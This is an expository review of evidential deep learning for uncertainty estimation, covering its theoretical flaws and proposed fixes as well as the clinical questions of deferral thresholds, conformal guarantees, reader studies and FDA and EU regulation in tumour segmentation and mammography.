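Bengs and colleagues set two minimal requirements for a training loss. The expected uncertainty should fall as the sample grows, and the distribution should converge to the true probability with unlimited data. They proved that a loss without a penalty fails, because the distribution that minimises it is a single point at every sample size. They also claimed that a penalised loss fails the first requirement if the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is too small and the second if it is too large.

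Shen and colleagues found a mistake in the proofs about the penalised loss. The proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero, but for a continuous distribution it is minus infinity. Any positive $\lambda$ therefore gives complete certainty an infinite penalty, so the claim about small values of $\lambda$ does not hold. The claim about large values becomes stronger, because no positive $\lambda$ lets the distribution converge to the truth.

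Bengs and colleagues also simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best distribution, which ranges from 0 for a single point to about 10 for a flat one. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the entropy fell from 7.4 after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. The uncertainty therefore shrank with more data, which seems at first to contradict the theory. However, the entropy depends almost entirely on the ratio of tosses to $\lambda$. It was 4.869 after 1,000 tosses with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and 4.870 after 100,000 tosses with $\lambda$ at 10. A single penalty for the whole sample would produce this pattern, as in ordinary Bayesian statistics, where the data eventually outweigh the prior. When a network trains on voxels, each voxel adds its own penalty, so the penalty grows as fast as the data. The simulation therefore probably understates the problem.

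### Why labels cannot teach a network its own ignorance

The same team argued that no loss is likely to solve this. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) started from proper scoring rules, losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting an honest probability. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are proper, which is why ordinary networks can learn probabilities from labels alone. They asked whether a loss could reward an honest distribution over probabilities in the same way.

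Suppose one forecaster is sure that the probability of tumour is 0.9, and another has a vague belief, described by a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 9 and 1. Both give the next label a 90% probability of being tumour. If a loss depends only on the report and that label, both forecasters expect the same loss from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, so no such loss can make each of them do strictly best by reporting their own belief.

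The theorem also rules out losses under which an honest report of uncertainty only ties for best. It covers losses that always favour a higher expected probability for the observed class, and losses that sometimes favour a flatter distribution but treat the classes evenly. Bengs and colleagues note that some conceivable losses fall into neither group. They explain that a distribution over probabilities could be checked only against observed probabilities, and a scan comes with labels instead. They conclude that learning how much a model does not know requires a Bayesian approach with a prior, which will influence the answer.

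Shen and colleagues limit this result to losses that compare the network's output with a label. If developers first construct a sensible target distribution by other means, a network can learn to match it directly, and the theorem does not apply.

### A reference to compare with

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed a target for evidential uncertainty. They imagined drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary network on each. For a given input, the spread of the networks' predictions shows how much the answer depends on the particular training set, and it shrinks as the training sets grow. They present this spread as what an evidential network of the same design ought to reproduce, not as the true amount of ignorance, since it depends on the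 network's design.

The experiment used one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1, with training data only in the lower half. The reference came from 100 ordinary networks trained on resampled data, and it was compared with evidential networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 points. Without a penalty, the evidential networks were almost completely certain everywhere. Adding a penalty widened their uncertainty, but it still differed substantially from the reference, most of all in the upper half, where they had seen no data. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 had little effect on this mismatch.

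In another experiment, they trained 40 evidential networks on the same 1,000 points, varying only the random starting weights. Without a penalty, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, so the amount depended on when training stopped. They also tested the type of loss that Zheng and Yu use for captioning, whose value does not depend on the amount of evidence. With this loss, the evidence varied widely between networks. Different starting weights could therefore change the vacuity of Zheng and Yu's keywords with little effect on the predictions, unless the penalty determines the amount of evidence.

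Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. They conclude that evidential uncertainty has only a relative meaning. A voxel with a vacuity of 0.2 may be more doubtful than one with 0.1, but neither number measures how much the model has left to learn.

### Ranking without measuring

The order of the scores may be enough for some purposes, such as colouring a map or sorting patients for review. Jürgens and colleagues think this is why evidential networks have often done well at detecting out-of-distribution images. They hypothesise that the scores may roughly estimate how common an image's features were in training.

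Shen and colleagues offer a different account, in which an evidential network is a detector of unfamiliar images described in other terms. Training pushes the total strength up towards $1/\lambda$ on familiar images, and some methods also push it down on a set of unfamiliar examples. An established type of detector does almost the same thing with the sum of an ordinary classifier's exponentiated logits, without any Dirichlet distribution. One of their experiments fits this account well. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and smaller values always detected unfamiliar images better. A developer who chose $\lambda$ to improve detection would therefore make the network as certain as possible about everything it had seen, regardless of how much data that was.

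Some researchers accept the criticism and use the method anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which infers the relevance of search results from clicks, treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It uses an entropy penalty and stops training early to prevent the distribution from collapsing to a point. This is reasonable for a search engine, where a poor estimate does little harm and developers can check its usefulness against later clicks. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) treats reliance on heuristics as a weakness and builds an alternative on possibility theory, a different mathematical framework for partial knowledge.

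Researchers have only recently begun to define what it would mean for epistemic uncertainty to be calibrated. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) observes that this has received little attention and proposes an error measure for it. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) gives a condition under which a stated variance can be read as epistemic uncertainty. The condition is that, among all cases to which a model gives the same expected probability and the same variance, the true probabilities have exactly that variance.

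Suppose a model gives 1,000 voxels an expected tumour probability of 0.5. In one case, every voxel is ambiguous, with a true tumour probability of 0.5. In another, half are certainly tumour and half are certainly healthy, but the model cannot tell them apart. Ordinary calibration is perfect in both cases, but the epistemic variance should be 0 for the ambiguous voxels and 0.25 for the mixed ones. Outlines from two experts would help to distinguish the two cases. If the experts' labels were independent, both would mark tumour at about 25% of the ambiguous voxels and 50% of the mixed ones. None of the medical studies described so far tested vacuity this way.

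### Using several networks

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of a single network. Uncertainty due to limited data means that other networks could fit the data equally well but give different answers, and one trained network contains no information about those answers. The researchers therefore train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This spread serves as the target distribution, which the labels cannot provide.

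The method, called Bootstrap Distillation, was the best or nearly the best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both at detecting unfamiliar images and at identifying misclassified ones. Its advantage over standard evidential networks was clearest on CIFAR-100, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. The tests included no medical images. The final network needs only one pass per image, but developers have to train all the other networks first.

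The meningioma ensemble of Guennoun and colleagues partly follows this logic, because each of its five evidential networks trained on a different sample of the data. According to the theory, disagreement between the networks is a better measure of epistemic uncertainty than the spread of any one network's Beta distribution, which depends on the penalty the team chose for that network. Young proved, for two idealised kinds of training, that disagreement is not a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty either.

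### Counting similar examples

A more direct fix is to make the evidence a count. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, first derive the same fixed vacuity, $K/(K+1/\lambda)$, in a different way. They show that evidential training is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a model where every training image has its own class probabilities and its own prior. In such a model, seeing more images never adds to the evidence about any one of them.

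Their method, DIP-EDL, replaces the learned total with an estimate of how many training examples lie near the new one:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + n\,\hat f(x)\,\hat p_k(x)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\hat f(x)$ is the estimated density of training data around the input $x$, and $\hat p_k(x)$ is the class probability from an ordinary classifier. If the classifier gives a tumour probability of 0.9 and $n\hat f(x)$ is 500, the parameters are 451 and 51 and the vacuity is 0.004. If $n\hat f(x)$ is 5 instead, the parameters are 5.5 and 1.5 and the vacuity is 0.29. Where training data are scarce, the vacuity rises and the prediction moves towards an even split.

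Carlotti and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and spectra of astronomical objects. For each, they measured classification accuracy on familiar inputs and the area under the ROC curve for telling those from unfamiliar ones. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| | Standard evidential | DIP-EDL | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits** | | | |
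| Accuracy | 0.917 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Detecting Japanese characters | 0.912 | >0.999 | 0.983 |
| **Photographs (CIFAR-10)** | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.754 | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Detecting other photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.759 | 0.900 | 0.907 |
| Detecting house numbers | 0.752 | 0.966 | 0.963 |
| **Spectra of galaxies and quasars** | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.496 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Detecting stars | 0.493 | 0.679 | 0.743 |

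The standard evidential network trained poorly here, with accuracies that varied widely between runs, so the ensemble is the better comparison. DIP-EDL roughly matched the ensemble on photographs with a single pass, but was worse at detecting stars. Its ability to detect unfamiliar images came entirely from the density estimate. When Carlotti and colleagues removed that estimate, detection on CIFAR-10 fell to chance (0.50), while accuracy did not change. When they kept it and removed the classifier, detection stayed at 0.90 and 0.97.

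None of these datasets is medical, and applying the method to segmentation would raise a counting problem. A single scan can contribute thousands of nearly identical edge voxels. If each counted as a separate example, one patient with an unusual tumour would look like thousands of cases, and the vacuity for the next such tumour would be far too low. The count would have to reflect the number of patients more than the number of voxels. The density estimate for photographs also uses features the classifier has learned, so it can miss an unfamiliar image whose features resemble those of familiar images. Huang and colleagues' prototype layer has the same weakness.

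### Capping the evidence

In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) address a problem with the usual penalty, which does not apply to evidence for the correct class. A network can therefore lower its loss by inflating its internal features, and it may then produce large evidence for any image that strongly activates those features, including random noise. They replace the usual objective with one from variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian calculation. In practice, the new objective penalises the evidence for every class.

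They also change the last layer. Each class gets a learned direction $\mathbf r_k$ in feature space, and the evidence depends only on the angle between that direction and the image's features $\mathbf h$:

$$e_k=\log\Big(1+\exp\big[\gamma\,(\cos(\mathbf h,\mathbf r_k)-m)\big]\Big)$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $m$ are learned. If they were 20 and 0.5, evidence for a class could not exceed 10, and an image with a cosine of 0.3 would get evidence of 0.02. Features with a large magnitude no longer produce strong evidence unless they point in the right direction.

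Tang and colleagues trained networks to recognise eight types of blood cell in microscope images, then showed them microscope images of colon tissue and kidney cells, and crops of abdominal organs from CT scans. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for separating these images from those of blood cells, averaged over five runs.

| | Softmax | Ensemble of five | Standard evidential | Variational evidential |
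|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on blood cells | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Detecting colon tissue | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Detecting kidney cells | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Detecting organs on CT | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The standard evidential network did worse than chance on all three. Given a random blood cell and a random CT crop, it was more uncertain about the blood cell 85% of the time, although it was not trained on CT images and classified most of the blood cells correctly. The same type of network detected unfamiliar photographs fairly well on CIFAR-10, with an average score of 0.82, but this did not carry over to the medical images. Tang and colleagues suggest that staining and acquisition artefacts produce unusually large features, which a standard evidential layer converts into evidence.

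The variational network did much better, but its false positive rate still averaged 37% at a threshold with a 95% true positive rate. These cases were also easy, since any technician could tell a CT crop from a blood cell. The task was classifying images 28 pixels wide, so the results do not show how the method would handle a change of scanner or voxel-by-voxel segmentation.

The variational method also does not answer the main theoretical objection. Tang and colleagues justify evidential training with almost the same Bayesian reading that Carlotti and colleagues use to criticise it. Penalising every class stops the evidence from growing indefinitely, but the weight of the penalty still determines its final level, and more training data would not lower the vacuity as it does in DIP-EDL. Tang and colleagues prove that adding 1 to each class's evidence gives the tightest limit on the error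 for new images. Their proof assumes that the added number is at least 1, so it does not rule out smaller values, which matter when there are thousands of classes, as in captioning.

### Familiar and unfamiliar scans

A hospital's vacuity threshold applies only to the trained model it was set for. If a supplier retrains its software with a smaller penalty, the same scans get lower vacuities and fewer of them exceed the threshold, even if the outlines are no better. Lower average vacuity after an update also does not show that the new version has learned from more patients.

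Suppose a department checks an evidential network on 50 routine pelvic scans and finds that the voxels it mislabels are usually the uncertain ones. This result should hold for similar patients, because the network was trained on many scans like these. It is weak evidence about a patient with a metal hip if the training set had none. The loss was never applied to such a scan, so the evidence there depends on whatever features the metal happens to activate. That evidence could be low, which would warn the physician, or high, as it was for the CT crops in the blood cell test. The department would need to test the network on scans with implants to find out.

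A true measure of ignorance would instead miss some errors. Suppose a network has seen 500 voxels like a new one, all on a blurred edge, and half of them were tumour. With DIP-EDL the vacuity would be 0.004, which is correctly low because the network has little left to learn about such voxels. But whichever label it chooses will be wrong half the time, so a physician looking for errors in the outline would also need the expected probability.

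## What clinical use would require

A clinician who receives an automatic outline can accept it, correct part of it, or have someone redraw it. An uncertainty map could show where to look for corrections, and a single uncertainty score for the whole scan could trigger deferral, in which the software passes the case to a person because the score exceeds a threshold. The effect of low uncertainty would depend on the department. In radiotherapy, a physician reviews every outline before treatment, so low uncertainty would at most justify a quicker look. In breast cancer screening, it could mean that no radiologist sees the images.

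### The cost of a threshold

Suppose software outlines tumours on 1,000 scans and fails on 50. The hospital chooses an uncertainty threshold that flags 200 scans, including 40 of the failures. Reviewers find nothing wrong with the other 160. The 800 scans below the threshold go ahead without review, and 10 of them (1.25%) are failures. The table compares this threshold with three alternatives.

| | Failures caught | Failures accepted | Failure rate among accepted scans | Reviews that find nothing |
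|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 0 |
| 200 scans at random | 10 | 40 of 800 | 5% | 190 |
| 200 most uncertain scans | 40 | 10 of 800 | 1.25% | 160 |
| 400 most uncertain scans | 47 | 3 of 600 | 0.5% | 353 |

Reviewing 400 scans instead of 200 catches seven more failures and adds 193 reviews that find nothing. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of a review and a missed failure. Let $c$ be the cost of a review, $h$ the harm done by a failure that gets through, and $d$ the share of that harm that a review prevents. A review is worthwhile when the scan's chance of being a failure, $p$, satisfies

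$$p>\frac{c}{d\,h}$$

If a department considers a missed failure as bad as 40 wasted reviews, and reviewers always correct the failures they see, the cut-off is 2.5%. The extra 200 reviews find failures in 3.5% of the scans they cover, so they are worth doing. If reviewers prevent only half of the harm ($d = 0.5$), the cut-off rises to 5% and the extra reviews are no longer worthwhile. In the radiotherapy experiment by Guberina and colleagues, about 70% of the original error remained after physicians had corrected the outlines, so $d$ may be well below 1.

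A network cannot learn $h$ from scans and outlines, so someone has to choose it. Patients and staff have different interests in that choice, because patients bear the consequences of missed failures and staff do the reviews. A supplier that ships its software with a default threshold has made the choice for both. The failure rate of current practice is a reasonable benchmark, but few departments have measured theirs.

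### Errors that matter to the patient

Studies often count an outline as failed if its Dice score falls below a cut-off, but the cut-offs differ. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) uses 0.70 for gliomas, a common family of brain tumours. *Automated segmentation performance and uncertainty in pediatric diffuse midline gliomas* (Laslo, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.8 for an aggressive childhood tumour with no clear edge. An outline scoring 0.75 would therefore count as a failure in the second study but not in the first.

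Laslo and colleagues also measured how segmentation errors affect the assessment of treatment response. They ran a current segmentation network on 403 MRI scans of 107 patients from several countries, taken before and after treatment, and the median Dice score was 0.77 to 0.81. For 51 patients with repeated scans, they classified each tumour's response from its change in volume, once with manual outlines and once with automatic ones. The automatic volumes changed 10 of the 51 labels (20%). Most of these changes relabelled stable or growing tumours as partial responses, because the network outlined too little tumour on scans taken after treatment. A doctor relying on such a label might continue a treatment that was not working. With only 51 patients, the true share of changed labels could be from about 11% to 33%.

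The error did not cancel between scans, because it differed before and after treatment. Suppose a tumour stays at 20 mL, and the network outlines 19 mL of it before treatment and 12 mL after. The tumour appears to have shrunk by 37%, yet the second outline has a Dice score of 0.75 and would pass a cut-off of 0.70. An outline that missed 5 mL on one side and added 5 mL on the other would have the same score but exactly the right volume, so the Dice score does not show which outlines give a wrong volume.

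An interval around the tumor volume bears more directly on the clinical decision than a Dice score does. *Evidential Deep Learning Ensembles for Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation and Volumetry*, a thesis from the University of California San Francisco, tests on diffuse midline glioma the kind of interval that Guennoun and colleagues built for meningiomas. The intervals would have to widen on scans taken after treatment to be useful for the patients Laslo and colleagues describe.

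Expert ratings are another option when there is no later decision to check. In *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation* (2025), three experts rated the outlines for 53 test cases from one to four stars. Four stars meant the outline was usable as it stood, three that it needed minor adjustments, two that it was in the right location but needed major changes, and one that it was completely wrong. This scale nearly matches the choice between accepting, correcting and redrawing an outline, so a study could test whether uncertainty separates the four-star outlines from the rest. For radiotherapy, the dose to the missed tissue would be a better measure, because a physician may not be able to tell from the scan which small gaps the safety margin covers.

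### Finding the failed cases

Laslo and colleagues also tried to predict which outlines would fall below a Dice score of 0.8. Their best classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 ± 0.05. It combined the outlined tumour volume with a numerical summary of the whole scan from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on brain MRI. Neither input is an estimate of the segmentation network's uncertainty.

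If a classifier has an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, and its scores for good and bad outlines follow two bell curves of equal width, it has to flag 34% of the good outlines to catch 80% of the bad ones. In the example of 1,000 scans with 50 failures, that means 367 reviews instead of 200. Catching 80% of the failures with 200 reviews would require an area of about 0.90.

The failure rate also matters. The cut-off in the glioma study lies close to the median, so about half of the outlines must have fallen below it. In 1,000 such scans, the same classifier would flag about 570 and miss 100 failures among the other 430. No clinic would accept that 23% failure rate unless the cut-off was too strict and many of those failures were harmless.

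Tumour volume is also a good predictor, but small tumours get low Dice scores more easily, so part of the classifier's success may come from how the score is calculated. Any uncertainty estimate should therefore predict better than volume alone, which can be measured directly from the outline.

*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* found that the network's own segmentation uncertainty identified poor outlines, and that this held at Dice cut-offs other than 0.70. The size of the effect varied with the share of outlines that counted as errors, as it must for some measures, including lift, which the paper reports. Lift usually means the failure rate among flagged cases divided by the overall failure rate. In the example, it is 20% divided by 5%, or 4. If half of all outlines are failures, lift can never exceed 2, however good the uncertainty estimate. Results from two hospitals with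 different failure rates are therefore hard to compare unless the studies report those rates.

Another alternative that needs little computation is a second network that predicts the quality of the first one's output. *BrainLesion Suite* (2025), a software package for analysing brain scans, includes a network trained to predict how experts would rate a glioma outline, and its predictions correlated strongly with their ratings. Such a network needs only the scan and the outline, so a hospital could use it with commercial software that reports no uncertainty. However, training it requires rated outlines, and it could be as unreliable as the segmentation network on scans from an unfamiliar machine.

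Studies should compare evidential uncertainty with all of these on the same patients, and also with softmax entropy after temperature scaling, which did well in the ultrasound audit by Song and colleagues. The most useful comparison for a department would be how many failures each method finds in the first 200 reviews. The evidential studies described so far don't report this.

### A threshold fixed in advance

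The most complete test of deferral comes from breast cancer screening, where the software classifies images instead of outlining tumours. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom. The AI cleared or recalled a woman on its own only when its prediction was certain, and two radiologists read every other examination, as is normal in the Netherlands. Using 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht, Verboom's team chose the thresholds for these decisions on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

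| | Hybrid reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 61.9% | 100% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The difference is about two cancers among the roughly 20,700 examinations in the test group. The AI separated cancers from healthy breasts better when its predictions were certain (an area under the ROC curve of 0.96) than when they were uncertain (0.87). On the examinations it handled alone, it found 85.4% of the cancers, compared with 88.9% for the radiologists. The best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region, which requires no Dirichlet distribution and so is another simple baseline for evidential methods.

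The study shows how to choose a threshold, but not how well that threshold would work elsewhere. Both groups came from the same screening programme, and the examinations dated from 2003 to 2018. Even if the software is equally good at another hospital, the same threshold can let through more failures if they are more common there. In the example, the threshold catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 17% of good outlines. If the new hospital has 150 failures per 1,000 scans instead of 50, the same rates leave 30 failures among 737 accepted scans. The failure rate among accepted scans would rise from 1.25% to 4.1% without any warning from the software.

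Evaluations should also report results by patient group. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain AI score. This does not worsen their care, because two radiologists then read their images as before. The danger is in groups for which the software is wrong but certain. If 80 of the 800 accepted scans in the example show metal implants, and those 80 contain 6 of the 10 failures, the failure rate is 7.5% for scans with implants and 0.6% for the rest. The overall rate of 1.25% does not show this difference.

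Patients may also object to a threshold that is statistically acceptable. In the Dutch study, the AI would have made about 19% of recalls without a radiologist. Verboom told RSNA that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that having radiologists check the AI's recalls too may be more acceptable. She hopes that commercial products will include uncertainty estimates. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, her team is planning a prospective study to test the strategy on new patients.

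### A guarantee for the threshold

Besides correcting volume intervals, conformal prediction can set a deferral threshold with a guaranteed limit on the chance that a failed scan goes unreviewed. For the 50 failed scans in the example, the threshold could be the fifth lowest uncertainty value. If the next failed scan is exchangeable with these 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the uncertainty ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and goes unreviewed is 5/51, or 9.8%.

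In general, with $n$ known failures and a tolerated miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest uncertainty among them, where

$$k=\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With fewer than 9 known failures at a tolerance of 10%, or fewer than 19 at 5%, $k$ is zero, and the hospital has to review every scan to keep the guarantee.

The guarantee holds for any score, even a random number, but with random numbers the threshold would flag about 90% of all scans. Calibration limits the missed failures, and the quality of the uncertainty estimate determines how many scans need review. A hospital could use vacuity as the score despite the theoretical doubts about what it measures.

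The guarantee has two limitations. First, it holds only on average over the sets of 50 failures that a hospital might have collected. About one set in 20 gives a threshold that misses more than 17% of failures, and the hospital cannot know whether its own set is one of them. Second, it limits the share of failures that escape review, so the failure rate among accepted scans still depends on how often outlines fail. At a miss rate of 10%, 5 failures per 1,000 scans escape review if 50 outlines fail, and 15 if 150 do.

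Clinical practice is most likely to break the exchangeability condition, as happened with Alijani and colleagues' volume intervals at new institutions. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can change the failures, and retraining can change the scores so that an old vacuity threshold flags almost nothing. Gheiji and colleagues cite large evaluations in which uncertainty estimates got worse when new images differed from the training data. Restoring the guarantee requires a new set of known failures. At a failure rate of 5%, a hospital has to check about 1,000 scans to find 50.

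### Whether clinicians decide better

Deferral helps only if people do better than the network on the scans it passes to them. In one part of the glioma study, 36 people outlined the tumour on 12 image slices, and Laslo and colleagues measured their uncertainty about the contour. This uncertainty had a correlation of 0.9 with the network's segmentation error. If each slice counts as one data point, the true correlation could be from about 0.67 to 0.97, but even the lower figure suggests that slices that are hard for people are also hard for the network. Laslo and colleagues take this as support for using a model's uncertainty to estimate how hard a scan is to outline. The correlation also means that a reviewer may have little to add on some of the flagged scans.

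*Improving confidence in MRI-based auto-segmentation via uncertainty assessment* (Kallehauge, Ren and Lassen-Ramshad, 2026) compared two models for segmenting organs that radiotherapy beams should spare in patients with brain cancer. One was a standard nnU-Net, and the other was a variant with a deeper encoder, the half of the network that extracts features. Both were ensembles of five networks, trained on 55 patients and tested on 15 from the same hospital. The uncertainty in the table is mutual information, which measures how much the five networks disagree.

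| | Standard nnU-Net | Deeper variant |
|---|---|---|
| **Optic chiasm** | | |
| Dice | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Calibration error near the boundary | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| **Pituitary gland** | | |
| Dice | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Calibration error near the boundary | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Uncertainty | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Brainstem** | | |
| Dice | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Calibration error near the boundary | 0.02 | 0.02 |
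| Uncertainty | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Kallehauge and colleagues count the variant's lower uncertainty as an improvement, but on the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, uncertainty fell by a factor of 2,000 while the Dice score also fell slightly. The chiasm's score ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 across patients, so there were plenty of errors to warn about. An ensemble shows near-zero disagreement when all five networks make the same mistake. The variant's better calibration is a real gain, but its disagreement map would have given a physician less warning.

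They conclude that the variant reliably flags uncertain voxels, but they did not test whether the flagged voxels were mislabeled. They acknowledge that future studies should measure the effect on treatment plans and editing time, and test whether the maps direct physicians to regions that need correction.

Some researchers simulate the physician instead. In *Uncertainty-Guided Handshake* (2026), software flags uncertain parts of a glioma's boundary, and a program gives the flagged voxels their correct labels. The test covered a public dataset and patients from a hospital in Texas. The paper describes the result as a theoretical upper bound, because real reviewers tire and disagree. If the flagged region contains 80% of the wrong voxels, the simulated physician removes 80% of the error. If real physicians left 70% of that error in place, as in the experiment by Guberina and colleagues, they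 would remove only 24% of the total. The paper measures workload as the flagged share of the true tumour volume, which may be a poor guide to the time a physician would spend.

Studies with real readers are scarcer, and they mostly concern AI suggestions without an uncertainty display. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. When the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was normal, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell by 32 percentage points. Eye tracking also showed that their eyes settled on the images less often.

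A blank area on an uncertainty map could mislead physicians in the same way as a wrong "normal" reading. Suppose physicians catch 60% of failed outlines when they check all outlines with equal care. With an uncertainty display, they catch 90% of the flagged failures but only 30% of the others, because an unflagged outline looks safe. If the software flags 40 of 50 failures, physicians catch 39 instead of 30. If it flags only 20, they catch 27, fewer than without the display. With these numbers, the display helps only if the software flags more than half of the failures.

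How readers respond to a model's confidence also depends on their expertise. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital, in which a language model gave 10 readers diagnostic advice with its reasons. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, but good-quality reasons could also lead readers to rely on wrong suggestions. The team thinks expertise may protect against this. If so, a confidence display would be riskiest for less experienced readers, who might want it most.

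*Toward uncertainty-aware manual delineation of brain tumours using eye-tracking and image-derived features* reports a survey of 18 medical professionals in Switzerland, who gave uncertainty marks on manual outlines a median usefulness rating of 8 out of 10. They had radiotherapy planning and communication with colleagues in mind. The survey was small and covered only outlines drawn by people, and favorable opinions of the marks don't show that they improve decisions.

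A trial of evidential uncertainty could randomly assign scans to three arms: the outline alone, the outline with a map of softmax entropy, and the outline with a map of vacuity. It would measure the error and dose after correction, the time taken, and, separately, how many errors physicians missed where the map was blank. None of the evidential studies described so far has done this.

### After deployment

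Once software is in use, a hospital learns mostly about the software's mistakes on flagged scans, because only those get a full review. In the example, reviewers would record 40 failures among 200 flagged scans, and the 10 failures among the accepted scans would stay hidden unless a patient came to harm. The record would look the same if the hidden failures rose to 50.

A hospital could detect failures among accepted scans by reviewing a random sample of them as thoroughly as the flagged ones, but the sample has to be fairly large. At a failure rate of 1.25%, an audit of 100 accepted scans finds no failures 28% of the time. The hospital would need to audit about 300 scans without finding a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The audits would also supply failures for recalculating a conformal threshold. Using only flagged failures would bias the threshold, because scans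 are flagged for high uncertainty.

The share of scans that the software flags is easier to track than its accuracy. If that share falls from 20% to 10% after an update, the network may have become more accurate, or it may have become more certain without becoming more accurate, as the deeper networks in the radiotherapy study did on the optic chiasm. Telling which happened requires checking the network's outlines against reviewed ones.

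### What the rules say

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. Its main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a non-binding draft from January 2025 with appendices on transparency, performance validation and usability testing. According to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the labelling should cover the model's performance, all known limitations, how the manufacturer monitors performance, and metrics or visualisations that put the output in context. An uncertainty map seems to fit the last item. A manufacturer could also report under "known limitations" that the map had missed errors on scans with implants.

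Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finalising this draft one of its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A related FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. It covers changes that a manufacturer describes in advance so that it can make them later without a new application. For an evidential network, such a plan could specify how the manufacturer will reset the uncertainty threshold each time it retrains the model, and on which scans.

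Rules for software that writes radiology reports are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Taylor reports that the agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI this fiscal year. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the discussion paper ranks risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm follows from relying on a wrong output. The same two factors are relevant to who should set an acceptable failure rate. Software that clears a mammogram without a radiologist acts far more independently than an uncertainty map shown to a physician who checks every outline, so it should need stronger evidence for its threshold.

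In the European Union, AI-based medical devices must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, and those that an outside body must assess also count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include transparency, human oversight and accuracy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which became law in July 2026, postponed these requirements for medical devices until 2 August 2028. The European Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how to meet both sets of rules without duplicating work.

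The division between the two sets of rules may still change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to products on the market before August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. A supplier of segmentation software would therefore need to know whether adding an uncertainty map, or retraining the network that produces one, counts as a significant change.
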